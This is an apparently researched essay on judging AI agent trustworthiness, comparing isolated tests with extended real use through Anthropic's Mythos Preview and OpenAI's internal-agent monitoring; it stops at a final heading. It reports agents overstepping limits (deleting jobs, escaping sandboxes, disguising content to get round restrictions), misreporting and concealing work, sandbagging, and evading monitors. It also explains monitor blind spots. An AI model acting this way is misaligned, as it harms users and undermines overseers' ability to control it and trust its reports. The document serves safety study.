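# Judging whether AI agents can be trusted: extended joint work compared with isolated tests

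## Trust, trustworthiness and the two kinds of evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, files or a web browser. People who give work to an agent seldom watch every step, so they need a reason to rely on it. One worry is that the agent lacks the ability to do what they ask. The other is misalignment, which is a tendency to act against what its users or developers intend.

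Evidence about misalignment comes from isolated tests and from extended collaboration. In an isolated test, researchers run the agent on prepared tasks, apart from real work and usually with no human partner. In extended collaboration, people and an agent share real work over many sessions, and the agent's conduct during that work is the evidence. Researchers disagree about how much extended collaboration exposes that tests miss. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of misalignment and on who is looking for it.

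### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent, and trustworthiness is the property of the agent that would justify that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction for people, treating trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. On its account, trusting someone means being vulnerable to them while relying on them to be competent and willing to do the thing in question. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar distinction for machines, between competence trust and alignment trust. An agent can deserve one without the other. For example, an agent that programs superbly but deletes whatever obstructs its task deserves competence trust but not alignment trust.

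Suppose a firm's staff trust a bookkeeping agent because it has a handsome interface. They would go on trusting it if the vendor put a much worse model behind the same screens, so this is trust without trustworthiness. Trustworthiness can also exist without trust, as when another firm leaves a careful, accurate agent switched off because its screens look dated. The example adapts one from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020), which turns the swap into a procedure. The procedure is to measure how far people trust the model, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, the model's quality wasn't causing it. Trust calibration is the usual term for the desired match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is.

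Jacovi and colleagues also insist that trust needs a stated "contract", meaning the particular behaviour the person expects. An agent may be trustworthy for drafting code but not for deploying it, and evidence about the first contract is little help in judging the second.

According to the encyclopedia entry, past some threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less the first trusts the second. If a reviewer checks every action an agent takes, the agent is given little trust, however long the arrangement has lasted, but its record can help someone decide when to stop checking.

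### What isolated tests do well, and what they miss

To build an isolated test, researchers write a task, set up a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and decide in advance what would count as bad conduct. They then run the agent, often many times, and score the trajectory, which is the full record of a run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Because the set-up stays fixed, they can repeat the test on each new model and vary one thing at a time. Data from deployed use are realistic, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, but nobody controls which cases they contain, whereas test builders can choose exactly the cases that bear on one contract. A developer worried about an agent wiping backups can write a task in which a backup blocks the agent's progress, rather than wait for that to happen in use. Researchers can also run these tests before any customer uses the model.

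*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, illustrates what an isolated test can detect when it is designed to measure misconduct. The agents often appeared to complete their tasks while overstepping boundaries. On system tasks, violations of the integrity of the computing environment, such as installing extra software packages, reached 53%. Ordinary scoring, which measures only whether the task was completed, registered none of this. When a test misses misconduct, sometimes only the scoring is at fault, and a better isolated test can fix the problem.

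Other gaps are harder to close, including the length of the interaction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents. Developers rarely gave a full specification at the start. They refined their requests turn by turn and often changed direction after seeing what the agent produced. A complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. The benchmarks used in earlier failure studies, by contrast, set the task in advance and involve no real developer.

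Another gap is variety. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the point as a small formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

Here B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M the model, S the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and C the context, including who uses it and who oversees it. They imagine two clinics running an identical model. One passes questions straight to the model, while the other adds a routine that makes it ask about medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems respond differently to a question about a drug interaction, and testing M alone could not reveal the difference. A test result therefore applies only to the extent that S and C stay the same, and a test suite can cover only a limited number of combinations. The same team audited eleven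 well-known benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helped the user to check it. They would keep model-level tests but want claims to match the level of the evidence.

The last gap is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, which can distort results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines a security incident involving a model from the developer Anthropic, describes both. A test overstates misconduct if the model thinks it is in a simulation and does things it would not do in real use, and understates misconduct if the model recognises an alignment test and behaves well because of it. The main problem is suspicion caused by giveaways in the test environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that if the task itself looks like a test, it would probably arouse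 the same suspicion in real use, so the result still carries over.

### What extended collaboration adds

Joint work involves long tasks, obstacles that nobody planted, users who differ in skill and patience, and consequences that surface after the session has ended. It can also reveal patterns that appear only across sessions. In software projects, Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with misalignment, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without it. A test that resets the sandbox after each run cannot show this pattern. Damage in real work can also reach systems outside the project. This happened in 7.82% of damaging episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate more, compared with 1.60% in code editor sessions.

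Tang and colleagues use "misalignment" broadly, and 17.82% of their episodes involve code that was simply faulty, which is mostly a matter of skill. Their sessions are real but brief, with a median of three user messages in code editors and five on the command line, so the study is better evidence about real work than about long working relationships. It also has no control group, since no two developers gave their agents the same job.

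### Who does the noticing

Extended collaboration has three possible observers, and they see different things.

The human partner knows what they wanted and has to use the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked an agent to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added some code and announced that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only when the user challenged it. The routine was discarding every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The agent's report gave no sign of the failure, which the user discovered by restarting the server. Partners do much of the work of catching such errors. Among the few episodes in Tang and colleagues'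 data that reached a visible resolution, 91.49% needed the developer to push back, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%.

An automated monitor is a model or program that reads trajectories and flags conduct for human review. It can read far more than any partner, and boredom doesn't affect it. But it can flag conduct only in the trajectories it receives, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that coverage gaps do occur in practice. Strong monitors are expensive, so developers often run cheap ones broadly and save the better ones for activity they judge risky.

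The later auditor, who may be the developer or an outsider, reviews logs with time and hindsight. After misconfigured cybersecurity tests let its Claude models reach the open internet, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Charnock and colleagues argue for giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, because most third-party testing so far has been done before release and through external interfaces.

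Joint work deserves credit for exposing an agent's behavior only when the agent's partner noticed it. A monitor or auditor would have found the behavior by reading logs, and someone could have read the logs of a test in the same way, as Anthropic's scan shows.

Developers and annotators can also disagree about how often agents misreport their work. Going by developers' complaints, Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of 16,118 episodes. That is about 3,640 cases, in at most 18% of the 20,574 sessions. Yang and colleagues had annotators check 435 work reports, one per session, against records of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The comparison is rough because Yang's sample came from only one of the two collections that Tang's team used, and Yang's team counted unsupported claims as well as false ones. Still,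 one would expect such a gap if developers let many bad reports pass without complaint.

### Three kinds of misalignment

Overeager action is an unauthorised step taken to finish the assigned task, with no sign of any further goal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures it in an isolated test, using harmless tasks with a clearly marked boundary and no reward to game. In joint work, the boundary may be a remark from an hour ago, or something the user thought too obvious to mention. Tang and colleagues describe agents that took a question about the code as permission to change it. A test can catch overeager action if its builders think of the right obstacle and mark the boundary, but real work also presents obstacles they did not think of. The user has a fair chance of noticing overeager action in joint work, at least when the unwanted change is visible in the result.

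Misreporting is a false or unsupported account by the agent of its own work, whether or not it intends to deceive. In the cases that Yang and colleagues classified, overstated success was by far the most common form, at 69.3% of claims, sometimes alongside real edits and passing checks. A test that scores only the final state of the files will miss a false report, even though comparing the report with the trajectory would reveal it. The report matters much more in joint work because the person often uses it to decide whether to look any further, so misreporting makes them less likely to catch it.

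Strategic deception means behaving well while watched in order to pursue a hidden goal later. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) restates the standard concern that selection favours agents that pass the selection criteria, including any that behave well only when monitored. Such an agent would try to pass a test it recognised. It would also behave well in joint work for as long as it believed someone was checking, so months of good conduct are consistent with both an honest agent and a deceptive one. Joint work might expose the deceptive agent if it slipped, or if it acted on a real opportunity to misbehave that it did not suspect was a trap. A partner who sees only finished work would have difficulty noticing either.

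### The case for testing people and AI together

Advocates of interactive evaluation focus on harms that can't be seen in any single reply. A student who talks to a companion chatbot every day for months may come to rely on it for decisions, even though each reply would pass a safety check. These advocates object that most evaluations score single answers, assume one generic user, and examine the text even though the harm lies in its effect on a person. They want scenarios built around what users are trying to do, and measurements of how people's beliefs and behaviour change. Their main concern is how AI affects people, which only partly overlaps with whether an agent stays within its instructions.

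Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI system solve a task jointly. They argue that such tests would steer development towards helping people instead of replacing them, and would measure qualities like interpretability and helpfulness directly. A project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, specifies the parts: a human participant, an interface that fixes what each side can see and do, and a scoring rule. For a given model *i*, the team's performance is

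Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where K is the computing budget and L the minutes of human time. Evaluators can then compare the person alone, fᵢ(0, L), the AI alone, fᵢ(K, 0), and the pair. The derivative ∂fᵢ/∂L gives the value of one more minute of human attention. For questions of trust the weak spot is Y. An agent that ignored its permissions and finished early would score well unless the scoring rule penalised it. Centaur evaluations also need not last long, and an afternoon with a recruited participant is a different thing from months with a colleague.

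Cost is the usual objection to such proposals. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) grant much of it in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, acknowledging that recruiting and measuring people is slow. They suggest three tiers: solo benchmarks for quick, cheap screening, simulated human partners for refining a design, and real participants for systems close to deployment. In their view, solo and team tests measure different things, and the mistake is to treat what solo tests measure as the only thing worth measuring.

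The argument for keeping adversarial tests central, meaning tests built to provoke bad conduct, is that serious failures are rare in ordinary work and damage real projects when they happen. Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues analysed, drawn from more than 20,000 sessions, 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. A test can repeat the same temptation a thousand times in a sandbox, where nobody loses anything. It can also give an agent with a hidden goal an opportunity that ordinary work might not present for months. The difficulty, again, is that an agent that recognises the temptation as a test can resist it, and the test then records good conduct.

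## Claude Mythos Preview: a 24-hour test, then weeks of use inside Anthropic

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic released in April 2026 to a small set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's abilities, tests and risks, describes the tests Anthropic ran before this internal use and the misconduct that came to light during it. The case therefore offers a fairly direct comparison of an isolated test with extended real work, though nearly all the evidence comes from the company that built the model.

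### A day of testing

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot (a saved version of a model still in training) as soon as its results on tests during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that the company worried a misaligned version could do damage from inside Anthropic's own systems. The company therefore kept the first usable version out of agentic tools, such as its coding agent Claude Code, for 24 hours while a small group tested it. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

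The testers came from the alignment, interpretability and security teams and ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. These included:

- an enlarged automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another in invented scenarios
- a variant of that audit with the model's internal representations of being tested suppressed
- tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities
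- measurements of how much reasoning the model can do in a single pass, without writing anything down
- a replay, in which the model responded to a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents while a monitor read the results
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results
- improvised attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's root cryptographic keys

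The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended that internal use go ahead. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report, defines a coherently misaligned model as a single, broadly consistent agent whose bad aims influence most of what it does, even if it hides them well. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain situations, possibly very rare ones, so the testers' recommendation did not rule out occasional bad conduct. Anthropic treats its audits as better evidence about coherent misalignment and relies more on internal use and monitoring to detect the context-dependent kind.

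In the 24-hour review, the model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But the review also found problems. The model was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at finishing covert side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and it sometimes misrepresented its work by inventing completed steps or submitting mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. The review did not reveal how far the model would go to finish a task.

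### What came out in use

Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal deployment. Nearly all of them, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model, from before Anthropic made some of its most effective training changes.

In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model did this in a way that took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user. The request was legitimate, but much of the disruption fell on people who had no part in the conversation.

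Another early version was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public page of GitHub, a code-hosting site. The employee hadn't wanted it made public. As with the evaluation jobs, the model seems to have been overeager.

A few incidents also involved concealment. An early version of the model came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions explicitly prohibited. Instead of reporting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during such episodes, they found features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

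An isolated test can reveal serious misconduct if it gives the model enough freedom to act. At least one incident on the company's list came from a behavioural test rather than real work. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

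Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to finish assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a journalist's account, reaches a similar conclusion and calls the examples it describes fairly low stakes. In one, a model that had no tool for deleting files emptied them instead. That description seems fair for the emptied files, but less so for a model that hides that it broke its instructions, because concealment makes every other kind of misconduct harder to find.

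### What the monitor's percentages count

Anthropic's main monitoring system reviews logs after the event. Two monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6 flag suspicious behaviour. One reads the model's output, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts. Another stage discards common false alarms and summarises what remains, and researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week. The rates Anthropic published are shares of completions, which are single responses from the model.

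| Conduct counted | Share of monitored completions |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a restriction in order to finish the user's task | below 0.01% |
| Starting a helper agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | below 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% |
| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | below 0.0002% |

The attempts to get round restrictions were never subtle and often failed. They were most common when the model lacked access it needed, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. When staff asked early versions to look for security flaws, the models occasionally added flaws to a sandboxed copy of the software and dishonestly presented them as discoveries. The monitor found no clear dishonesty in the final version, but that version still, very occasionally, put confidential material on externally accessible pages for the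 benefit of Anthropic employees.

These rates are easy to misread, because a long session contains many completions. Suppose a session has 200, and each independently carries a one in 10,000 chance of an attempted workaround, which is the ceiling of the published range. The chance of at least one attempt in the session is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

The true figure is probably lower, since the published rate is an upper limit and attempts are likely to cluster in a few troubled sessions. Still, a rate "below 0.01%" of completions could mean that a heavy user encounters an attempt now and then.

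The rates also include only what the monitors recognised. Anthropic tested its prompt-reading monitor on seven internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk. The version used during early deployment flagged six, and its replacement flagged five. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system and found a strategy that the monitor almost never caught, although Anthropic doubts the model would discover it on its own.

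A flag also has to reach a person to be useful. In two incidents Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the later stage didn't pass them on to researchers, probably because it prioritizes conduct that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic evidently learned of the deletions some other way, perhaps from the people whose computing jobs were deleted. The system did surface several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

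### Why the review missed the worst conduct

Anthropic acknowledges that the most concerning behaviour "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use", and gives several reasons.

In much of the audit, a second model plays the user and makes up the results of the commands that the tested model runs. This simulation is hard to keep convincing over a very long transcript, but the serious incidents tended to occur in long sessions on computers connected to a network.

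The worst acts are also rare. The monitor found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. If testers drew 2,300 sessions at random from the same work, they would have less than a 0.25% chance of including one. An audit has better odds only where its designers have thought of the kinds of situations that tempt a model to act this way.

The small size of the test group also limited what the test could find. Limiting access protects the company's systems, but a handful of testers will encounter far fewer situations than a whole workforce. More hours would help only partly, because the variety comes from many people doing different jobs. And with only a day, the testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

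The replay used real prompts rather than invented tasks, but staff had presumably written those prompts for earlier, weaker models. Once they had Mythos Preview, they gave it more powerful access and checked in with it less often. A week of old prompts can't include the requests people make only after they find that a model can handle them.

Across much of training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, always to complete its task. Anthropic saw loosely similar shortcuts before deployment and was somewhat concerned, but could not tell how they would carry over to real use. Part of the failure was therefore in predicting what known behavior would lead to, which a better search for new behavior would not have fixed.

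Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the "center of gravity" for control. They want more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The case supports them on overeager action, but it also shows the drawback of their approach, since Anthropic learned about the model's recklessness partly by losing work to it. The company plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

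### Better scores and worse incidents

Anthropic also ran a much broader version of the automated audit on the final model. It used about 1,150 scenarios, most of them written by Anthropic's researchers, covering misuse, opportunities for misaligned conduct and routine work. Two investigator models, Mythos Preview itself and a variant of Claude Opus 4.6 with weaker guardrails, each ran every scenario, for about 2,300 sessions in total. The investigators could write instructions, play the user, make up tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen measures.

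Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors on nearly all the safety measures. Its deception scores were less than half those of Opus 4.6, and it used tools less recklessly. Both sets of sessions showed the same overall trends, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the model grading its own work leniently. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

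These two judgements can both be true because they measure different things. Roughly,

expected harm = N × p × h

where N is the number of occasions on which the model could misbehave, p is the chance that it does so on each occasion, and h is the average damage when it does. The audit compares p across models. Internal use also changed N and h, because staff gave Mythos Preview harder tasks, more access and less supervision. To take invented numbers, if p halves while N quadruples and h triples, expected harm rises sixfold.

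Anthropic illustrates this with a mountain guide who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that this makes the risk look like one that clients freely accept from a trusted expert. They think AI is more like an aircraft engine, and the public like the passengers. Their objection is reasonable as a point about who bears the risk. The users who lost work in the incident with the evaluation jobs, for instance, hadn't agreed to it. But a more reliable engine, like a more careful guide, can still increase the overall risk if it is used for more dangerous trips.

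Part of the contrast also arises because the published audit scores are for the final model, while nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions. Anthropic isn't entirely consistent about how those versions compared with Opus 4.6. In one passage it describes them as less prone to unwanted actions, but in another it attributes the rise in incidents mainly to wider use and partly to their "incrementally worse behavior". If the second account is right, p was not falling the whole time.

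Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested could also have improved its scores. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. When they suppressed the underlying representations, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests that awareness isn't the main explanation for the scores. But Anthropic notes that its researchers didn't try the suppression in the most realistic set-ups, where the model worked on real sandboxed computers. The company treats data from real internal use as free of this problem, though ordinary work is less varied and less adversarial than a test.

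To check its audit methods, Anthropic also trained a deliberately misaligned model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit missed this model, although audits had caught the misaligned models in all three previous exercises. The monitor did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Ordinary work inside Anthropic wouldn't have exposed the misalignment either, even though it appeared only across sessions, because nothing in the way staff were using the models triggered it.

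Anthropic then drew on real use to improve its tests. The published audit included scenarios that continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly. Anthropic also built a new test that starts the model partway through a difficult task, short of time, with nobody to ask and a destructive shortcut available. The final model took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and gave up too readily in a further 0.5%. Isolated tests can measure this recklessness quite well once somebody knows to look for it, but Anthropic learned how serious it was from internal use.

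### What staff, the monitor and outside partners noticed

In casual reports on the final model, staff complained most clearly that it was overeager, pressing on with tasks when obstacles should have made it wait for a person. Anthropic regards this as a milder and more common form of the reckless acts. Staff therefore encountered the everyday version of a tendency that the monitor detected in rare cases of deliberate workarounds and dishonesty. Staff also reported things that a misalignment monitor would not be expected to flag, such as the model's dense, jargon-filled writing and, more favorably, its refusal to accept wrong conclusions from its helper agents.

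Staff also caught specific errors. While working with one employee on a technical tutorial, the model said that a training run had finished. When the employee doubted this, the model found that it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. Internal reports of problems also included a case closer to misreporting, in which a user had asked the model to speed up some code. After optimising it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58.

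General impressions were less reliable. In the first weeks, staff credited the model with several major research contributions, but investigation showed that each was smaller than they had thought, or of a different kind.

Staff also had less chance to notice problems as they delegated more. Early testers described being able to "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours, and several engineers found that their own ability to check the work had become the bottleneck. The model's mistakes could be subtler than those of earlier models and take longer to verify. Anthropic counters that its employees know the model's usual faults and generally review its work. This may be true, but reviewing finished work would not necessarily reveal a workaround.

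Pilots with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, but this is weak evidence because the pilots were small and the worst conduct is rare. The automated monitor covered Anthropic's internal users, so evidence from the partners depends on what they noticed and chose to report. If Anthropic had relied on such reports from its own staff, it would have missed the dishonesty that only its monitor found. Anthropic is also somewhat reassured by the record of its earlier models, but gives that argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was so large.

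Monitoring has continued to find similar conduct in the model's successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, rates it slightly behind Mythos Preview on broad behavioural measures and reports that it interpreted users' permissions too liberally in early internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved working around safety checks or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. In that report, Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, including four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

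## OpenAI's internal agents: months of monitoring and one paused model

OpenAI has also reported on the conduct of agents that its own staff use. In March 2026 it described five months of monitoring its internal coding agents and compared what the monitor caught with what employees had reported. This report is mainly relevant to who notices misconduct. In July it described an unreleased model that behaved badly enough in internal use for the company to withdraw it temporarily. That report is mainly relevant to why earlier tests had missed the misconduct.

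### What the monitor read

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) explains that coding agents inside an AI company have access to some company systems, can study how the safeguards meant to restrain them are built, and may sometimes be able to tamper with those safeguards.

OpenAI built its monitor on its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor receives the full conversation, including the agent's tool calls, their results and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). It looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it assigns suspicious cases a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who investigate. People see only the conversations the monitor flags, which protects the privacy of everyone else's work but makes a case the monitor misses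 unlikely to reach a reviewer. Because the review happens after the agent has acted, it can't prevent the conduct it finds. OpenAI hopes to shorten the delay until checks can happen before an agent acts.

The monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were trying to provoke misconduct.

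If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and each conversation counts as one trajectory, moderate alerts came from at most one trajectory in 20,000. The rate in ordinary work was lower still. These rates depend on where OpenAI set the threshold and on who was using the agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a judge model to look for severe misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained severe cases of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission, and 1.8% contained severe overstatement of success. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Both groups were scored by the same rules, and their different models and tasks may explain the gap. Another company therefore couldn't assume that OpenAI's low rate would hold for its own staff.

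In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent was denied access to something and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into pieces that wouldn't look alarming individually, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the agent's standing instructions had encouraged this. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them. A test of the model without those instructions could easily have missed the problem.

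OpenAI concluded that its agents were too willing to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, and it found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. But an agent's motive isn't always clear from a log. One agent received the same question about the time hundreds of times and began replying with text that resembled malicious instructions to whoever was asking. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

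### Employees as detectors

According to the March report, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Anyone relying on employees' reports alone would have seen only part of the misconduct.

Employees who see only the finished work can easily miss a workaround. Reporting also takes effort, so the number of reports probably understates how much odd conduct people noticed.

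Users can also give useful signals without meaning to. OpenAI has used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with these signs were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a problem. This helps investigators decide where to look, but it is a weak signal on its own. If 1% of other conversations contained a problem, about 2% of the flagged ones would, and the other 98% would be false alarms.

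The match with employee reports is weaker evidence about the monitor's own reliability. Suppose employees filed 20 reports and the monitor misses one in ten incidents of the kind they report. The chance that it would catch all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

A monitor with substantial gaps could still get a perfect score on 20 reports. A perfect score on 100 would be much stronger evidence that the monitor works, but only for the kinds of incidents employees tend to report.

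Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to incidents, the method gives

N = M × E / B

where M is the number the monitor found, E the number employees found, B the number both found, and N the estimated total. Here B equals E, because the monitor found everything the employees did, so N equals M. Taken literally, this means the monitor missed nothing. But the method assumes that whether one detector catches an incident has no bearing on whether the other does. An incident that leaves a visible mess is easy for both a person and a monitor to catch, while subtle sabotage may escape both.

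OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor misses in open-ended real work. In a separate exercise, an agent tried to sabotage code changes and the monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI notes that the exercise was easier than real deployment in several respects. The monitor also didn't cover a small share of traffic, less than 0.1%, mostly in custom or local set-ups. With 20 million trajectories, that could still be up to 20,000, and these less common set-ups are a likely place for unusual conduct.

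### Can a model be trusted to report on its sibling?

When Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, presented the system publicly, one reader objected that the company was using its latest AI to watch itself. If GPT-5.4 had a hidden goal, the monitor and the agent might both have it, and the monitor might withhold what it saw.

Williams agreed that OpenAI needs to watch for and measure collusion, but argued that the most powerful models should be the main monitors for now. OpenAI checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. Most of the misconduct it sees is an obsession with completing the task or seeming to complete it.

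This is a good answer for overeager action, because a monitor has no particular reason to cover for an agent that cuts corners to finish a job. It is less convincing for strategic deception, because the evidence that OpenAI's agents aren't scheming comes largely from the monitors whose honesty is in question. Older monitors help if any hidden goal is new, but they help less if one generation of models can pass the goal to the next through training.

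Another reader pointed out that employee reports are a low bar, and asked how the monitor performed against attacks designed to evade it. Williams replied that a model would have to come up with such an attack itself, and that its planning would probably be visible to a monitor because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. Williams added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority.

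That reply was reasonable in March, but it relied on a property that later models have partly lost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. This is evidence that Astra can evade the monitors, but not that it is inclined to, because the researchers had asked it to. But Transformer reported that month that Williams was by then "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks it didn't like.

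OpenAI's monitoring has since become more elaborate. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and finally a human response. The probes are useful because they don't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI now also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which partly answers the objection about the low bar.

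### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to the model and monitored its work.

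Previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier. This model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Even a small chance of success per attempt adds up if a model makes enough attempts. Suppose each attempt to get round a barrier has a 1% chance of working. An agent that gives up after three attempts gets through about 3% of the time. One that makes 200 attempts gets through

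1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of the time. In practice the difference could be larger, because an agent can learn from each refusal what the barrier responds to.

Persistence also makes earlier test results harder to interpret. If a test records only whether a model broke out, a model that looks for a weakness and fails gets the same score as one that never looks. OpenAI notes that earlier models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" on one task and gave up, which suggests that some of them may have looked for them.

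The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. During an internal evaluation, the new model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging. Under the contest's rules, entrants were to submit their code publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. After about an hour of trying, it found a weakness in the sandbox that blocked outside access, and it submitted the code.

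OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and learned from it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*, the writer Ed Zitron mocks the phrase "escaping sandbox" as a dramatic way to describe a model ignoring its instructions. The model did ignore an instruction about where to post, but the contest's rules gave it a conflicting one, which left some room for confusion. There was much less room for confusion about the sandbox, since the model found the way blocked and then spent an hour looking for a way through.

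### When every step looks acceptable

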